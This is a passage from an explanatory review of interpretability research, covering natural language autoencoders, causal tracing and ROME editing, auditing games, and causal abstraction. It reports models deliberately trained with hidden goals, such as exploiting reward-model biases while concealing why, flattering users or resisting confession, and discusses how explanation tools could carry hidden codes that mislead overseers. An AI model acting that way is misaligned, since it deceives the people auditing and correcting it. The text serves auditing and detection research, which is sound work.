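In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description alone, which serves as a check on the description. In July 2026, researchers tested this check by changing only the text an NLA first trains on. An NLA first trained on deliberately false text rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although almost all of its claims were false.

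### Two models and a round trip

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and produces an activation. Researchers score the reconstructed activation by explained variance, which they also use for sparse autoencoders.

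Plain copies of the target do this badly because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut texts off at random points and save the target's activation at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so its list is a guess. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's description. After this stage, reconstructing activations from the verbalizer's descriptions typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.

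Reinforcement learning follows, without any further descriptions from Claude. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of the same activation h, and each earns a reward based on

−‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training makes the better-rewarded explanations more likely, and the reconstructor meanwhile learns to bring its output closer to h. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the way it wrote after the supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

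### What keeps the text readable

The reward depends on the explanation only through R(z), the activation the reconstructor produces from it, so a true explanation, a false one and a string of gibberish all earn the same reward if they produce the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective" forces the text to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the explanations stay in fluent English because of the supervised start and the drift penalty. The penalty compares the verbalizer's word choices with its earlier ones, so it doesn't test whether a claim is true.

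Early experiments at Anthropic removed the supervised start. In some runs, the explanations then degenerated into garbled text even as explained variance rose. Someone who looked only at explained variance might have concluded that the supervised start was unnecessary, even though it made the explanations legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no numbers for these runs, so it is unclear how often this happened.

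The paper's appendix describes a second informal ablation. The team had applied a logarithm to the reward because a few unusually large activations in one model, Gemma-3-27B, produced extreme errors. They later began scaling all activations to the same length, which removed the reason for the logarithm. Dropping the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered one set of test results, but it made the explanations much better written, with the same explained variance.

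The team also tested whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered explained variance only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely more on ordinary meaning than on specific wording. This is some evidence against a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a false explanation stays false when it is reworded or translated.

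### Praise for Carthage

The July 2026 experiments used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained on 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000, and their control reached an explained variance of 0.70, against Anthropic's 0.75. In the other versions they changed only the descriptions that Claude supplied for the supervised stage, so this is a component ablation of the starting text alone.

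In the first version, every description ended with Cato the Elder's demand that Carthage be destroyed. After the supervised stage, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, even though the drift penalty favoured keeping it. A sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor distinguish activations, and it uses some of the 150 tokens allowed for each explanation.

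The researchers then asked Claude to include a love of Carthage in its descriptions, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. Only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 training steps and 0.6% after 200, even though this should have been harder to remove. At the end of training, 2 in 1,000 explanations still mentioned the city, but they didn't praise it.

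Reinforcement learning can therefore remove text that doesn't help reconstruct the activation. But a false claim may remain if it varies with the activation and so helps identify it.

### Deliberately false descriptions

In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly.

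To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 divide the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and score how true each claim was of its text. They call a true claim "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing anything the target model computed.

They also trained a version on only the last paragraph of each description. In a follow-up, they trained one that began by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. They did not report plausibility for either version.

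| Starting text | Final explained variance | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Last paragraph of usual descriptions | 0.67 | – | – |
| Last 64 tokens of the text | 0.67 | – | – |

At the end of the supervised stage, the reconstructor explained 33% of the variance when given Claude's false descriptions and 61% when given the usual ones. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of that gap but did little to make the claims true. In the control, it reduced the share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds.

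The control NLA and the version that started from falsehoods both explain about 70% of the variance, so the score is almost no help in telling them apart (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Yet the control makes about 11 times as many plausible claims. Explained variance can't be used to show that an NLA's explanations are true if it barely changes when nearly all of the remaining true claims disappear.

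The difference of 0.02 may be due to chance. When the researchers trained a new control for the follow-up, it scored 0.67, about the same as the quoting version. They suggested that chance variation in reinforcement learning might explain why it fell short of 0.70. If so, retraining the same NLA can change its score by more than switching to false starting text did.

However, the experiment compares an NLA that is mostly wrong with one that is almost always wrong. No version of the NLA for this model was mostly right, so a truthful one might still score higher than either.

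The quoting version shows that many kinds of text can satisfy the objective. After the supervised stage, its round trip explained 19% of the variance, compared with 35% for the new control, but it caught up during reinforcement learning. Its explanations read like invented passages in the style of the original. For a text about a television network's trouble with a web developer, it got the gist right but the details wrong. For a quotation from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote a solemn passage about friendship.

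### Why the last paragraph matters most

These scores may come mostly from a few true words in the explanations. *Some observations about NLA explanations* tested this on Anthropic's released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, using activations from 40,000 tokens. Almost all of the explanations that its author read described the kind of document, then quoted and explained some of the nearby text, and finally discussed the last token. This format probably comes from the supervised stage, because the instructions to Claude require the final feature to describe the very end of the text.

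Deleting the first two paragraphs barely affected reconstruction, while deleting the last one greatly increased the error. The test used a finished NLA, whose reconstructor was trained on all three paragraphs, so some of the increase could come from the unfamiliar format. But an explanation without its first two paragraphs is also unfamiliar, and the reconstructor still worked well on it.

Retraining the Qwen2.5-7B version with last paragraphs as the starting text tests the same thing as deletion. This version reached 0.67 after only 540 steps of reinforcement learning, so the other paragraphs of the starting text added at most about 0.03. Its verbalizer could have learned to include other information during training, so the result doesn't show that the last token is enough. Still, deletion and retraining have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the last paragraph matters most.

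This also explains how the NLA trained on falsehoods could do so well, since Claude's false descriptions usually got the ending right. Anyone who has the text already knows its last token, so much of an NLA's score may come from information that is useless for interpretability.

Another experiment suggests that much of the usual text is unnecessary. NLAs for Qwen3-8B were trained with a small penalty subtracted from the reward for every token in the explanation. A penalty of 0.001 per token made explanations 28% shorter without lowering explained variance, and a penalty of 0.002 made them about 40% shorter but lowered explained variance by 0.015. With the largest penalty, the verbalizer wrote little more than the last few words of the input. Explanations became shorter partly through terser wording, so these percentages don't measure how much of the content was unnecessary.

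### False claims that carry information

The other possible explanation is that the false claims are informative because they vary consistently with the text. If a verbalizer always mentions cakes when the text is about dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "cake" indicates text about dogs.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this idea into a proof. Let V be the verbalizer and let π be any consistent rewriting of its explanations that can be undone, such as swapping "dog" and "cake" everywhere. Now build a second NLA:

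V′(h) = π(V(h))  and  R′(z) = R(π⁻¹(z))

The new verbalizer rewrites the explanation, and the new reconstructor undoes the rewriting before it reads the text. The round trip is unchanged:

R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Both NLAs have the same explained variance on every activation, but someone reading the second one's explanations will think that texts about dogs are about cakes. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out.

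The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for them in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on that wording but still responded to true claims, so the false wording was a code specific to the two models trained together.

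For real language models, the evidence favours the simpler explanation that the score depends mainly on the general gist of the text. Dingeto took explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. This noticeably affected reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words.

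Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped that the reconstructor might help separate true claims from false ones. Deleting true claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations increased the error more, on average, than deleting false claims, but the pattern was too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true.

### Larger models and other rewards

The starting-text experiments used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used, so their plausibility figures may not apply to better NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

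This NLA explained 61% of the variance, less than the Qwen2.5-7B control, but its claims were plausible far more often. The models, texts and judges all differed, so the comparison doesn't measure how accuracy depends on model size. Still, choosing between these two NLAs by explained variance would favor the one with less accurate claims.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. They counted a claim as confabulated if the text contradicted it or didn't support it, and left out predictions and claims about hidden computation. In their finished NLAs, 78% to 84% of claims were confabulated. In Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models, the figure ranged from 76% to 93%. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, had the 76% figure,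 so size alone didn't solve the problem. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only 7.4% of claims were supported, close to the 7.6% in the earlier experiment, which used a different judge and different texts.

Lek and colleagues also found that confabulation rose during reinforcement learning as reconstruction improved. This agrees with the Qwen2.5-7B control, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. It is unknown whether the models, the training or the judges explain the difference.

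An explanation can contain many false claims and still be informative. When a language model read only the explanations from the released NLAs, it picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The explanations also got better at distinguishing closely related texts during training. Lek and colleagues therefore treat usefulness and truthfulness as properties that need separate measurements.

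They then replaced the reward. The standard reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. For example, an activation might be equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the other two still average (0, 0), so the best expected reward doesn't improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help the reconstructor remove it. "Horizontal" does help with this, because it leaves only two candidates.

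Under Flow-NLA, the share of confabulated claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Average usefulness stayed similar. The new reward also required a different reconstructor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

An earlier version of the method, which Chalnev developed independently in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, began with different supervised tasks, such as predicting nearby tokens. Its descriptions often kept the structure of a text but changed the details. For example, the description of a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. The correct original was the closest of 1,000 candidates to the reconstructed activation 95.7% of the time, but a reader of the descriptions judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly only 72.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a linear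 probe on the activations.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, warns that explanations can be wrong and advises reading them for themes rather than single claims. Anthropic's researchers also try to confirm their findings with other methods, and they trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

One such confirmation is to edit an explanation and test the effect on the target model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation's theme from rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" replacing "rabbit" as the most common rhymes.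 This is better evidence than explained variance because it depends on the target's behaviour. But Šekrst and Geld argue that such tests don't show what the steered state is. In a similar experiment about rewards, the model's response to an edit could reflect a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

Denamganaï's experiments support reading explanations for themes, but also show that this can establish only a little. He measured how much of the gap between a reader's score with mismatched evidence and a perfect score an explanation closes. For Qwen2.5-7B, methods that used the explanation or the activation closed 58% to 74% of the gap when they had to identify which conversation an account described. When a language model had to pick the true account from close but false alternatives, the explanations closed only 12% for Qwen and about 25%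 for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%.

Another test was whether the NLA explanations would show if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which a reader could not tell from the conversation. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

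## Practical tasks with and without the interpretability step

Explained variance and similar scores only indirectly measure what researchers want from an interpretability method. Some studies instead test whether the interpretability step improves the outcome of a whole task, such as changing a fact that a model has learned or finding a flaw planted in it. These tests measure usefulness even when nobody knows the correct explanation. But the outcome also depends on how well a person or an AI agent uses the tool, and repeating whole tasks takes a lot of resources, so some of these comparisons rest on very few runs.

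### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Model editing aims to change one fact in a trained model without disturbing the rest. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model processes a fact, then changed the weights there with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

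1. The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the researchers save every activation.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. The restored run uses the same noise but sets one activation back to its clean value.

The effect of that activation is

P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

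A large effect means the activation carries information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

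ROME edits the last matrix of one MLP, W, which turns a list of neuron activations into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the neuron activations are a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first calculate the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the neuron activations on its last token over 50 short random texts that end with its name. They then search for an output, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

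Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the formula disturbs other stored values as little as possible. For example, if W and C are both the identity matrix, k\* is (1, 0) and v\* is (0, 1), the edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) but still leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

In a test on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded prompts. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts but reached only 87.9% on reworded prompts and 40.4% on prompts about similar subjects.

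Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were largest. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

### Testing the trace fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts, which can match even if tracing doesn't help with a particular fact. If the middle layers usually carry the most information and also happen to be easy to edit, both averages will peak there. A fact whose trace peaks at layer 20 might still be just as easy to edit at layer 6.

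In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits worked better at the layers where a fact's trace was strong. They used the natural variation in where different facts have their strongest traces, rather than removing the tracing step. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

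At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to edit. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more they could predict by adding the tracing effect:

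| Editing method and score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, original prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| ROME, reworded prompts | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, original prompt | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers to give the right answer despite noise | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Nearly all the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, so tracing had little left to predict. This problem doesn't apply to the second row, which covers reworded prompts. There, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of that.

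Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing, in case the two tasks were too different. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to answer correctly when its input contained the same kind of noise that tracing uses. Tracing helped most on this last task, but the 3.2-point gain shown in the table is small, though statistically significant. Even on this task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Results were similar for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

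### Where a fact is and where to change it

These results show that a fact's trace doesn't help researchers choose which layer to edit, but they do not show that the trace is wrong about where the model carries the information. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and the place where new weights can change the answer may be different. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, which they find surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage.

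Tracing may still have guided broader choices by drawing attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues point out that this evidence is also an average, and that a test on individual facts would be stronger.

Some later work has skipped the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of a software library, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". It doesn't compare this with a version that uses tracing, so it doesn't test whether tracing would have helped. Default layers may themselves be partly based on earlier tracing, as ROME's default for GPT-J is. A researcher could avoid tracing completely by editing a sample of facts at each layer and keeping the layer that worked best.

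### How the settings shape the trace

Causal tracing has its own components, and changing them can move or flatten its peaks. One is the number of layers that researchers restore at once. When they trace MLPs, they usually restore several neighbouring layers, because restoring one layer alone has little effect.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, the peak for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. Single layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15. The extra effect comes from an interaction between layers. They may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from passing between them.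 In either case, a sharp peak is a property of the window, not of the layer at its centre.

The type of corruption mattered too. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts in which they swapped the subject instead of adding random noise, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". With swapping, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Depending on the window, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. On some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping because noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, but they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise.

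Even the emphasis on the subject's last token depends partly on how researchers measure the effect. Using noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at that token was 1.74 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer. It was 0.77 times when they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers.

Hase and colleagues traced facts by adding noise, measuring effects as changes in probability and restoring activations over a window of five layers. Their conclusion also held with a window of ten layers and when they set activations to zero instead of restoring them. They did not test traces made by swapping subjects, which might predict edit success better.

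### Looking for a hidden goal

Auditing experiments test whether interpretability tools can help an auditor find a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. Several of them have used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues created in 2025 with a hidden goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired its goal. It first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model behaves oddly because it exploits what it believes to be known errors in reward models.

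Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play this game. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. This is a component ablation, since only the SAE's training data changed. The result suggests that the SAE was mainly a way to search the model's training data for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little use to an auditor who doesn't have the data, or if no particular documents caused the problem.

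Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. The success rates in the table come from Anthropic's announcement.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
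|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12% to 15% of games, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, with the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Won more often | No reliable gain |

The NLA's value depended on what else the agent had. When agents had only the first stage of training data, a text search for "reward model" led them almost directly to the invented documents, and the NLA was close to a distraction. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from later training and mainly searched there. This difference reflects the agents' search habits more than the tools.

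When an agent succeeded with the NLA, it typically got the model to show an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read the NLA's descriptions of the response, some of which attributed the behaviour to known biases of reward models. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but it helped them identify the common cause. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general. Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has named in advance. Auditing is such a task, so this result counts against their view, at least for SAEs trained on general text.

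The NLA may have succeeded without reading the goal from the activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the invented study, so it might have mentioned reward models from memory. An auditor with access to the weights might not care, since the clue is useful either way. To find out where the clue came from, researchers could start the verbalizer from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, or give the existing verbalizer activations from an unrelated model.

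The choice of layer may also have made the game easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described specific biases but didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose.

The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. This seems fair, but it helps tools that provide such evidence. Even with an NLA, agents without training data lost at least 85% of their games. Comparing success rates this low takes many games. A standard test needs about 110 games with each set of tools for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13% and 3%.

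### When a good tool does not help the agent

A tool that helps uncover one hidden behaviour may fail on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair had stronger training against confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

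All the agents could chat with the model. Some could also write the start of its reply (prefilling), have it write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second language model wrote many different prompts and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
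| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three techniques helped until the agent had a second model to apply them at scale. The agents had the same kind of access to the model under investigation either way, so the gain came from how they used that access. The gain may also reflect extra computing power, because the limit of 25,000 tokens per investigation did not count the tools' output, and agents with scaffolding could therefore see many more responses.

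Tools that read or change activations helped less than the scaffolded ones. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, provided little benefit on any kind of model. Tools that helped on easier models often lowered the success rate on harder ones.

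Sheshadri and colleagues also judged whether the tools' output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, without running the full agent. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate its useful output from noise, or had the right evidence but did not turn it into a correct guess. When a tool fails to raise the success rate, researchers need to check its output before deciding the tool is useless, because a more capable agent might succeed with the same evidence.

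A tool can also make one behaviour easier to find and another harder. In 41 of 64 investigations with Petri's transcripts, agents discovered that a model deferred too much to users, up from 17 without the transcripts. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The average success rate, which was slightly lower than with ordinary chat, doesn't show either change.

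### Withholding evidence from a mathematical agent

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison in mathematics. It describes a system in which an AI agent trains small networks on mathematical data, studies them and turns its findings into conjectures. The paper tests whether evidence from inside such a network helps an agent write a better mathematical rule.

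The problem concerned Schubert structure constants, which count the solutions to certain geometric problems. Three permutations determine each constant. The researchers had trained a small transformer to choose two neighbouring values to swap in the second permutation so that the resulting constant is positive. The agents had to write an explicit rule for making the same choice.

Two agents, both based on GPT-6.1 Sol, had 60 minutes each. They had the same tools and saw the transformer's answers on the same 320 pairs of examples. Only one also saw the effect of each attention head. To measure it, the researchers took the head's output from one example of a pair, inserted it while the transformer processed the other, and recorded how the answer changed. The researchers then tested both rules on 249 new pairs:

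| Result | Answers only | Answers and head evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a valid swap for both examples | 174 of 249 (70%) | 214 of 249 (86%) |
| Single examples with a valid swap | 423 of 498 (85%) | 457 of 498 (92%) |
| Pair success, with each group of related pairs counted equally | 70.8% | 80.3% |

Both agents' rules succeeded on 168 pairs. Only the rule from the agent with head evidence succeeded on another 46, and only the other agent's rule succeeded on another six. The 16-point lead for the agent with head evidence shrinks to 9.5 points when each of the 22 groups of related pairs counts equally, so part of the lead comes from larger groups.

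Unlike the auditing comparisons, this one varied only one kind of evidence, but it had only one session per condition. The 249 pairs are good evidence that one rule is better than the other, but they don't measure how much rules vary between sessions with the same evidence. Both rules used the same type of inequality. The better one also used a known technique called descent cycling and an extra criterion for choosing between the remaining swaps. An agent without the head evidence might have thought of these additions in another session. Repeating each condition ten times would show whether the evidence makes agents more likely to think of them.

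The agents also had to choose which of 19 sets of attention heads most influenced the transformer's answers. The agent with evidence about the heads chose the strongest set, but only by adding up effects it had already seen. The other agent had no basis for choosing and took the first set on the list, which was the second strongest. This part of the test therefore provides little evidence about usefulness.

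Zeng and colleagues also compared learned and random features of a Schubert network. The best of 1,024 SAE features separated zero from positive constants with an AUROC of 0.9854, while the best of 1,024 random projections reached 0.9855.

Another test compared two ways of choosing an agent's training examples. For every 2,048 constants calculated, targeted sampling found 432 hard cases, in which a constant is zero but simple tests don't reveal it, while ordinary sampling found six. Judged by the number of hard cases, targeted sampling was 72 times better, but the rules that two agents wrote from these examples differed on only one of 190 test cases. However, both agents' rules were correct on at least 188 of the 190 cases, so the test could show little difference between them.

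## Ablations in which removing a part changed the result

Many of the studies above found that a method worked about as well without one of its parts. In others, removing a part changed the result, and sometimes the score rose even though the method needed that part.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, change both in the same way and check whether the outputs still agree.

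Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a task with four items, in which the right answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

y = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

One algorithm checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and stores the answer as L, checks the second pair and stores that answer as R, and then compares L with R. For the input A, A, B, B, both L and R are true, so the output is "true". For A, C, B, B, L is false. If we run the algorithm on the first input but use the value of L from the second, the output changes to "false".

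If a network implements this algorithm, part of its activation should store L. Copying that part from the second input's run into the first input's run should also change the network's answer to "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The network may spread L across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map φ, which rewrites an activation h as a new list of the same length with certain entries reserved for L. A swap has three steps:

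1. Calculate z = φ(h).
2. Replace the entries for L with those from the other input, which gives z′.
3. Convert back with h′ = φ⁻¹(z′) and let the network continue from h′.

The map must be reversible, and researchers usually also require it to be linear, so that φ(h) = Wh, where W rotates or reflects the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, but researchers add it because they expect networks to store information along directions.

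### Removing the linearity restriction

Allowing non-linear maps can't lower the best achievable score, since the linear maps are still available. Sutter and colleagues proved that it can make the match perfect for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, at least one activation leads to each possible output.
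4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation corresponds to only one input, so an unrestricted map can calculate L from the input even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to the predicted output, because the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

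The proof doesn't show that training would find such a map, or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the linear map with a reversible neural network. In a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the information changes form there. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, although the task has only two possible answers.

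The researchers then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested. These models violate the fifth assumption because they can't do the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

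Removing the restriction to linear maps raised the score and exposed a fault in the metric. If an untrained network can match an algorithm perfectly, a perfect match is not evidence that a trained network implements the algorithm. Linear maps scored lower, but their scores rose roughly along with the language model's accuracy.

The linearity restriction is therefore useful, but that doesn't prove that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view on this evidence but say they cannot justify it formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

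A stricter test set offers some protection against this problem. An ordinary held-out test did not reveal it, since all the scores above come from examples the maps were not trained on. But when Sutter and colleagues also used different names in training and testing, the non-linear map scored poorly.

### A mask that hides nothing

A constraint can also be what makes an explanation informative. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train an image classifier together with a second network that decides which pixels the classifier may see. This second network produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the classifier receives

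M · x + (1 − M) · noise

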